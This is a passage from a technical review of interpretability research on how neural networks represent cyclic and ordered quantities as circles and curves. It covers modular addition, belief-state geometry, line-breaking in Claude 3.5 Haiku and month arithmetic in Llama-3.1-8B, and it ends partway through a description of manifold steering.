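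For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the lengths matched a circular year well, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence that colours form a circle of hues was weaker. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small were in almost perfect order along their curve but weren't evenly spaced. A logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. Modell and colleagues tried this scale after even spacing failed, so the fit needs confirmation on other models. If the fit holds, translation symmetry is only approximate for years in GPT-2.

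### Circles in models that do no calendar arithmetic

A word embedding is a table of vectors and can't compute which month comes five months after November. Yet its months form a circle, its years lie on a rippled curve, and a linear probe can read coordinates from it. These shapes alone are therefore not evidence that a language model does calendar arithmetic. Ripples alone are not evidence of design either. Modell and colleagues point out that bending a curve into more dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of the variable with a linear readout. This benefit is plausible, but ripples also appear in embeddings that have no later layers.

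Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found a similar gap for numbers. The vectors for 0 to 999 had strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and word embedding they examined. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in text had the same periods. Linear probes trained to read a number's last digit from its vector worked well on a transformer but were at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger. The LSTM's average vectors for the ten last digits differed, but the vectors for single numbers were so scattered that the groups overlapped. A periodic pattern in the averages therefore doesn't even establish that a linear probe can recover the variable.

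Karkada and colleagues' theory gives each word one vector, so it can't explain how a language model adjusts its representation of a word to the context. When they gave a language model the word "May" alone, the word's activation stayed off the circle of months at every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the activation moved towards its place on the circle as it passed through the layers. This change requires the model to work out which meaning of "May" applies.

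They also reject the conclusion that these shapes are mere by-products. They argue that the shapes matter because models use them, citing work on addition, analogies and line breaks. Later layers could learn to use a circle that came from text statistics, so an origin in co-occurrence is not evidence against use. But each claim that a model uses a shape needs its own evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a circle of months, yet Feucht and colleagues traced its month arithmetic to base-10 addition.

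## Small networks whose task and solution are known

The circle that months form in a language model's activity could come from word statistics, from practice at a task, or from both. Researchers who train a small network can separate these explanations because they choose the data and the task. They also know at least one correct way to do the task, so they can check the network's geometry against a specific calculation.

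### Adding numbers by rotation

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 3 is the remainder after dividing 15 by 12. If the numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. A network that stores each angle as a cosine and a sine can do this with two identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

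sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On the clock, 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.50). The cosine of the two angles' sum is 0.50 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.50 = 0. The sine is (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.50 × 0.50, which is 1 apart from rounding. This gives the point (0, 1), which is at 90°, the position of 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised its training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. In the full table of sums, every number appears equally often with every other number and with every answer. Co-occurrence, which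 can explain why the months form a circle, therefore can't produce one here.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's method from its weights:

1. The embedding places each number on five circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is at angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ is *k*/113 of a turn. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and the layer after it combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* into the cosine and sine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*).
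3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and add up the results from the five circles. The total is largest when *c* is correct.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. With five equally weighted circles, those scores are 5 and about 2.6.

Several tests support this account. The predicted cosines and sines explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations that feed the output weights. Replacing the network's outputs with the formula in step 3 lowered the error on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. For this network, these results support all four claims about a circle, including that the computation uses the shape.

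### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found another that starts from the same kind of circle. In the pizza method, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies halfway between them, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. On a 12-hour clock:

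| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Doubled | Answer | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 45° | 90° | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0 + 3 | 45° | 90° | 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 | 225° | 450° = 90° | 3 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | none | – | – | 0 |

The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza needs only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Units that set negative inputs to zero, as most small networks have, can compute absolute values easily. The disadvantage is that opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, where the direction is lost. The pizza's score for the answer *c* is therefore

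|cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

and the clock's score is the same without the first factor.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 59. One had normal attention and the other had constant attention weights. Both had almost perfectly circular embeddings. After the researchers isolated a circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. With only one circle left, this network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, whereas the normal-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In networks with intermediate amounts of attention, the method changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as attention increased.

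Many networks used neither method, even though the task has a natural circular solution. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict, requiring the four leading components to be almost pure waves, but some of the networks that failed it had clearly different shapes, such as lines and twisted curves.

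### Whether clock and pizza are the same

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks trained in the usual way never learn the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it. Their argument concerns the input to each neuron in the layer after attention, which they model as

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. If the phases are equal in every neuron, all the neurons' inputs are combinations of just two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the activity forms the pizza's filled disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons need the cosine and sine of each number separately, and the activity forms a torus. Neither case gives the clock's single circle of sums.

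Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that, with either kind of attention, the two phases were usually close. They also analysed a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. For its neurons with one frequency, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the activity plotted on them formed a disc. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of mixed by attention, the activity formed a torus.

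Other results in Zhong and colleagues' paper show that networks with normal and constant attention don't compute in exactly the same way, though they share most of their geometry at this stage. The two kinds of network differed strongly on a test of whether a small change to *a* affects the outputs in the same way as the same change to *b*, as it would in the pizza algorithm. Some neurons in the normal-attention networks also responded to *a* + *b* directly, which requires the multiplication that defines the clock algorithm.

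Part of the disagreement is about how abstractly to describe an algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe one template for every network they studied. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and the output picks the number that belongs to all the groups. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out this template. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description. Circular embeddings don't provide that detail, since they can lead to a disc or a torus in the next layer.

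### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a theory that predicts more complicated shapes. Their training data come from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. One simple example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can only assign probabilities to the three states, and updates them with each token:

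| Tokens seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random bit is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a belief state. With three hidden states, it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The general name for this shape is a simplex. If η is the list of probabilities before token *x*, the updated list is

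η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾)

where each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting *x*.

Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that has a three in four chance of being 1 if the sequence began "1, 0", and is certain to be 0 if it began "0, 1". A network that discards this difference will make worse predictions later, so according to the theory, networks should represent the beliefs themselves.

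Shai and colleagues' main test used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. Each token maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Sequences of two tokens give nine copies, sequences of three give 27, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal. They trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on this process and fitted a linear map from its final layer to the correct beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, including on the 80 per cent of inputs held out of the fit, and the match improved during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

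The fractal could reflect only the predictions that the network was trained to make, because beliefs in Mess3 are a linear function of the next-token probabilities. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It can distinguish beliefs from predictions because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95) and distances between predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31).

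This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers. Each part of a transformer reads from only one layer, so no part could read the whole shape at once. A hand-built transformer also solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this geometry to update beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how it could, with attention building up the belief by moving information within the simplex.

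As processes are added, a belief over every combination of their hidden states soon needs more dimensions than a network has. Five processes with three states each have 243 joint states, and describing a belief over them takes 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs with two dimensions each contain the same information. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks represent these beliefs separately, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others.

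### Equal computation, unequal variance

Researchers can also use networks with a known task to test their methods for finding shapes. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of the same input. Some features were simple and others were hard, including one that depended on the sum of four binary values. Even after a network had learned all its features, the simpler ones and those it had learned earlier took up more of its representation. A feature's share also depended on how common it was in the data and where it came in the output.

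Learning order accounts for only part of the bias. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. They suggest that complexity also matters because a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas the natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent.

A network can encode an easy feature with more variance than a hard one, which misleads any method that relies on the largest components. Suppose a network computes two independent yes-or-no features perfectly. It encodes the easy one as +3 or −3 along one direction and the hard one as +1 or −1 along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the first principal component holds 90 per cent of the total, and the participation ratio is 1.2. A researcher who keeps 90 per cent of the variance discards the hard feature,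 although the output layer can read it without error by using a larger weight. Distance-based comparisons have the same problem and can make two networks that compute the same features look different.

Large components can also contribute little to a network's output. The embeddings in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network contained six clear circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these three helped early in training by covering pairs of opposite numbers, and that later training made them unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues found a sixth frequency in their network's embedding that later layers hardly used. In both cases, the researchers had to remove components or trace the weights to find out which circles mattered.

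### From small networks to language models

Controlled training shows that a transformer can learn to compute with a circle, and that a theory of the data can predict a shape before anyone looks for it. Language models are trained under different conditions. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 passes over one table of sums, with weight decay strong enough to remove what it had memorised. A language model learns addition alongside many other tasks and can reuse a more general method, as Llama-3.1-8B does in calculations with months. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they expect the simplex for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream.

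*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a student model on natural-looking text generated by a language model steered through eight hidden states arranged in a ring. The student represented the belief over the eight states linearly. However, a control model that had seen the states equally often also did fairly well, because a long enough passage from one state is easy to recognise. The student's *R*² was only about 0.08 higher, and the paper attributes just this margin to learning how one state limits the next.

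Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models without training them. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov process, written as a string of letters such as "F Q V F Q", and fitted linear probes for the belief states on the last 5,000. For each of 40 processes, the best *R*² on held-out tokens was between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them before. In these 30, unlike in Mess3, the beliefs contain more information than the next-token probabilities, and the probes recovered more than those probabilities could explain.

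Balcells and colleagues also patched and steered the subspace that the probes had identified. The models' predictions stayed about as accurate, but became much worse when the researchers substituted an unrelated belief. Later stages therefore use this part of the activation, though they seem to do so imperfectly. The predictions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B were typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five tokens, even though its activations contained enough information for better ones. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often such geometry forms.

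The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker, because nobody knows the correct hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE directions that span a simplex and found 13 candidates. An SAE can produce such a shape by tiling a region, even if the model represents no belief. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the simplex predicted more than any single direction did. As preliminary evidence, Levinson reports that three groups passed clearly for activations near the corners and four passed for activations in the interior.

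## Tracing whether a language model computes with its curves

Nanda and colleagues worked out a small network's whole method from its weights. A language model has billions of weights, so researchers instead choose one behaviour and trace the components that produce it. One such study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break a line of text by rotating one curve against another. Another found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle but does not add months by rotating around it.

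### Deciding where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited length, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46.

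People can see when a line is nearly full. A model receives a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths, and the text never states the limit. The model therefore needs four quantities:

1. the number of characters in the line so far (42)
2. the line width, which it has to infer from earlier lines (50)
3. the space left (8)
4. the length of the next word, including the space before it (9)

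The line should break because the next word needs 9 characters and only 8 remain. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

The researchers first tried to explain this behaviour with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features responded to different ranges of the character count, much as place cells respond to different parts of a track. Most counts activated two of the ten, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

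This pattern suggested a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe could still predict the count, with an *R*² of 0.985, just as one can predict places on a curved map. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, which is evidence, at least for this curve, against the ever-finer tiling that Michaud and colleagues considered.

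### Counting characters with attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token it can attend to. It copies the most information from the tokens whose keys have the largest inner products with the query.

Haiku counts characters with several heads in its first two layers. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Each head's output is a rough estimate of the count, at about four characters per token, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. For example, one head attends only to the line break for about four tokens, and its output during that time corresponds to about 16 characters.

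The heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so together they cover the whole range of counts. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the outputs sum to a curve. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise it to 0.97.

### Rotating one curve against another

Line widths form a similar curve at the line-break tokens. To estimate the space left, the model has to compare a point on the count curve with a point on the width curve. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do this. Their query and key matrices rotate the two curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product is then large when the line is nearly full, and the head attends to the previous line break. A randomly chosen head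 in the same layer did not line up the curves this way.

A single circle shows why rotation works. Suppose that a count *i* is at angle *wi* and a width *k* is at angle *wk*. If the head rotates the count by a further *w*ε, the inner product is

cos(*w*(*i* + ε − *k*))

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by ε. If ε is 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and a count of 92 matches a width of 100, so the same head works for every line width. If the count and the width were single numbers along a line, the head could only multiply them. The product for a count of 42 and a width of 50 is 2,100, but it is 6,000 for a count of 60 and a width of 100, although only the first line is nearly full.

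A single head can't precisely measure how much space is left. One of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the same layer rotate the curves by different amounts, and the three outputs add up to a curve along which the distances are evenly spaced. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would need others, because a single head couldn't produce this curve. Their prediction is evidence that the geometric description captures how the mechanism works.

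### Comparing the space left with the next word

Late in the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. The activation contains the sum of the two, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. The boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91 per cent of the time.

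Some of the dictionary's features behave like this boundary. One group activates only when the next word is too long for the line and raises the probability of a line break. Another group activates when the word barely fits and lowers that probability.

The account of this last step is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model has some further way of handling words that consist of several tokens. They also leave open how it combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

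### Why ripples give finer resolution

A count needs only one coordinate, but placing 150 counts along a straight line would crowd them together, because a transformer rescales its vectors to a standard length before each computation. After rescaling, the points on the line span an angle of at most 180 degrees, however long the line was. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them clearly but take up 150 dimensions.

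A rippled curve is a compromise between separating neighbouring counts and keeping distant counts apart. If the 150 counts were evenly spaced around a flat circle of radius 1, neighbours would be 0.04 apart. Each count could instead have a position on three equal circles, which turn once, twice and three times over the 150 counts. The counts would then lie on a curve in six dimensions. With the circles shrunk so that the whole vector still has length 1, neighbours would be 0.09 apart. The three-turn circle alone would separate neighbours even more, but it would put counts that are 50 apart at the same point, which the slower circles prevent.

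Gurnee and colleagues derive ripples in a different way, starting with an ideal code in which each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. For counts arranged in a ring, the components are sines and cosines, as for the months in word embeddings. Keeping only the largest few components makes the similarities ripple, so that each count is similar to its neighbours, slightly opposed to counts farther away, and slightly similar again to counts beyond those. Haiku's activations have this pattern, and the peaks become narrower over the first few layers, as they should if the model is refining its estimate.

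The boundary heads also need a curve that a linear map can slide along itself. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points that attract their near neighbours and repel the rest, and the points settled into rippled curves that, in general, no linear map can slide this way. A linear map can slide a curve that combines sines and cosines by rotating each sine-cosine pair. Haiku's curve is close to this kind, since sines and cosines account for at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

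Since word embeddings have ripples too, the evidence that Haiku uses its curve has to come from the boundary heads and from interventions.

### Interventions and an illusion

Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading directions of the count curve from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed otherwise. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the estimate of the space left, which has its own two-dimensional subspace, also affected the decision.

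They also used their account to create an illusion. The string "@@" marks a new section in files that record changes to code, where the character count may need to start from a different place. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt, some counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, but a few, mostly strings that occur in code, had a large one. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

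The interventions support the claim that later stages read positions on the curve, although the detailed changes to the count were made on a single prompt. The main evidence for the stronger claim, that the computation uses the curve's shape, comes from the boundary heads, which compare counts with widths by rotation. This would not work with an arbitrary code for the counts. Together, these results are the best evidence so far that a large language model computes with a curve.

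### Line-breaking in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the curve in open models instead, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best *R*² of a linear probe for the count | Variance in first three components |
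|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 79% |

The models that predicted line breaks well also had smooth curves with the counts in order. Size alone doesn't explain the differences in prediction, since the largest GPT-2 predicted 20 per cent of the line breaks and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more.

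Every document had the same line width, so the count and the space left always added up to 150. A probe for one is also a probe for the other, so the test can't show whether these models compare a count with a width. In three of the models, the curve turned once in about 155 characters, close to the line width. This match is weak evidence about the mechanism, because PCA tends to produce waves about as long as the sampled range from any smooth data. T-Tech's results support the claims that the counts form a curve and that position on it tracks the count, but T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so the results don't test whether the models use the curve.

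### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues had already tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles of weekdays and months to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They intervened at the token for the day:

1. They trained a circular probe on the first five principal components of the activations.
2. They replaced the day's position on the circle with the ideal position of another day.
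3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that nothing else in it could identify the original day.
4. They ran the remaining layers and compared the model's scores for the old and new answers.

They repeated this for 294 combinations of a weekday question and a replacement day, and for 1,584 combinations with months. In early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The comparison with five components is uneven because that version left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still contain information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

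The circle that Engels and colleagues had found with a sparse autoencoder also worked, though in layer 8 of Mistral it was slightly less effective than the circle from the probe. In layer 6, the autoencoder's circle was still effective, but the circle from the layer-8 probe had almost no effect. The autoencoder's circle is therefore less likely to be a product of one set of prompts in one layer.

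These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but they don't show how those layers get from the day to the answer. They therefore don't establish Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

They also examined the final token, where the model produces its answer, and subtracted everything that the day and the duration could each explain separately. In layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested late layers might add with the clock or pizza method, but did not trace the addition itself.

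### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to the final token in layer 18. Like every layer, it has an attention part followed by a feedforward part, which here contains about 14,000 neurons. To find where the model combines its inputs, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace until swapping only that part of the activity between two prompts changes the answer as changing a chosen variable would. Researchers can test the duration and the month separately. For example, if they move October from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should become December.

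Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 93 to 99 per cent of cases for months, weekdays and hours. The paper's summary reports a rate above 95 per cent, but the rates for the input month and input hour were slightly below that. Just after the feedforward part, the success rate for the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer as a whole worked in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. The feedforward neurons in layer 18 therefore do much of the combining of the two inputs.

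When Llama adds numbers, it represents them with Fourier features, each of which places a number on a circle with a fixed period. The main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a number moves it 36 degrees, so 4 and 14 are at the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a similar code as a helix, which combines circles with a direction along which numbers steadily increase.

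"Six months after August" becomes 6 + 8, and each circle adds the two angles:

| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Sum (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° |
| 12 (not used here) | 240° | 180° | 60° |

The last row shows what a rotation around the month circle would give. The rotation would reach February directly because 2 and 14 are both at 60 degrees on that circle, whereas on the circle with period 10 they are at 72 and 144 degrees. A model that adds in base 10 therefore has to convert 14 to February afterwards, and Feucht and colleagues have not worked out how Llama does this.

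### Evidence for base-10 addition

Patches between calendar questions and ordinary sums can distinguish the two methods. Feucht and colleagues took the result of "6+8=" from layer 18 and inserted it into questions about months. The model then tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, the patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. On month questions, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

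Patches in the other direction, from month questions into addition prompts, are more informative. After a patch from "six months after August", the model tended to continue the addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60 per cent of cases, patches from month questions gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and they never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, a difference that a rotation around a circle of 12 would have lost. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the patch gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, which suggests that many of its errors come from converting the sum to a month.

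The month circle is also missing where the model would need it to compute the answer by rotation. At the final token, the answer began to emerge in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for the sum. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that part of the layer. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. They turned off either these neurons or all the others in the feedforward part of layer 18:

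| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The calendar figures cover durations of up to one full cycle. Accuracy remained well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

The neurons form groups by period. The outputs of the period-5 group, for example, add up to an arrow that points to the sum's place on the period-5 circle. Each neuron multiplies two quantities that it takes from the activation. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends mainly on the starting time by one that depends mainly on the duration. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and turning off just those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.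 The fast circles therefore help separate neighbouring answers, as ripples do for neighbouring character counts.

The evidence from steering is weaker. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to find the circles, then used them to set the sum in calendar questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, steering mostly failed for "three months after January", though it worked well for "seven months after January". Goodfire's summary of the research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. Steering at such strength shows that the circles can affect the answer, but not that they determine it at their normal size. The patches are better evidence because they insert activations that the model produced itself.

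Weekdays fit the account less well than months, perhaps because they have no standard numbering. The patches matched best with Monday numbered 5, but steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though the 28 neurons clearly matter for the task.

### How far the calendar results conflict

The two studies examined different models and different stages of the computation:

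| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Main interventions | Token for the day or month | Final token |
| Layers | Early layers, until about 15 to 17 | Layer 18 |
| Best-supported finding | Later layers read the day or month from a circle | The model adds in base 10, then converts the sum |

These findings are compatible, because Llama could read August from the month circle, copy it to the final token and add 8 and 6 there. The conflict is over whether the model reaches the answer by rotating around the month circle, and for Llama-3.1-8B the patches are strong evidence that it doesn't.

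Some doubt remains about the final token. In Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, Engels and colleagues found that part of the activation in layer 18 depended on whether the answer was an odd- or even-numbered month. A smaller part followed a circle with period 12, which Feucht and colleagues did not find in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This difference could be due to their methods. Engels and colleagues first removed what the month and duration explained separately, while Feucht and colleagues searched only the five largest components, where a weak circle would be easy to miss.

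The period-12 circle could also be a period-10 circle that the regression misidentified. The sums in this task run from 2 to 24, and over that range, aligned waves with periods of 10 and 12 have a correlation of about 0.88. A regression that includes only the period-12 wave would therefore pick up much of a period-10 signal.

The models' errors may count against rotation, which would treat December to January like any other step, but they don't settle the question. In the test by Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was greater. In the test by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions that passed December. That test used different wording, included durations of up to 12 months rather than 24, and considered only the model's scores for the names of months.

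Mistral 7B could still add by rotation. Feucht and colleagues did not test it, and they don't assume that other models work like Llama-3.1-8B. Patching activations from Mistral's calendar questions into addition prompts would test this directly. If "six months after August" produced 14, Mistral would probably be adding in base 10 as well. If calendar questions with sums of 2 and 14 had the same effect, Mistral would more likely be rotating around the month circle.

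## Steering along a curve, and whether the curve is continuous

Engels and colleagues usually changed the weekday inside a language model by moving the activation directly from one day's place on the circle to another's. Those experiments tested seven places on the circle but not the arcs between them. The arcs matter because, if the curve is continuous, a position between Monday and Tuesday represents something between those two days.

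In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, published in May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the arcs in small steps and found that the model's answer changed smoothly from day to day. In October, Gupta and colleagues moved activations in a similar way in an earlier layer, but the output changed in jumps.

### One curve for activations and one for outputs

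Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model has almost finished working out its answer. They used similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each task they built two curves:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and compute a centroid for each correct answer.
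2. Fit a cubic spline through the centroids. A cubic spline joins short cubic curves end to end so smoothly that the joins don't show. This one passes exactly through every centroid, and for weekdays and months it closes into a loop.
3. For each prompt, record the probability that the model gives to each day, and put the rest of the probability in a category called "other". Average these probabilities for each correct answer.
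4. Take the square root of each average probability and fit a second spline through the resulting points.

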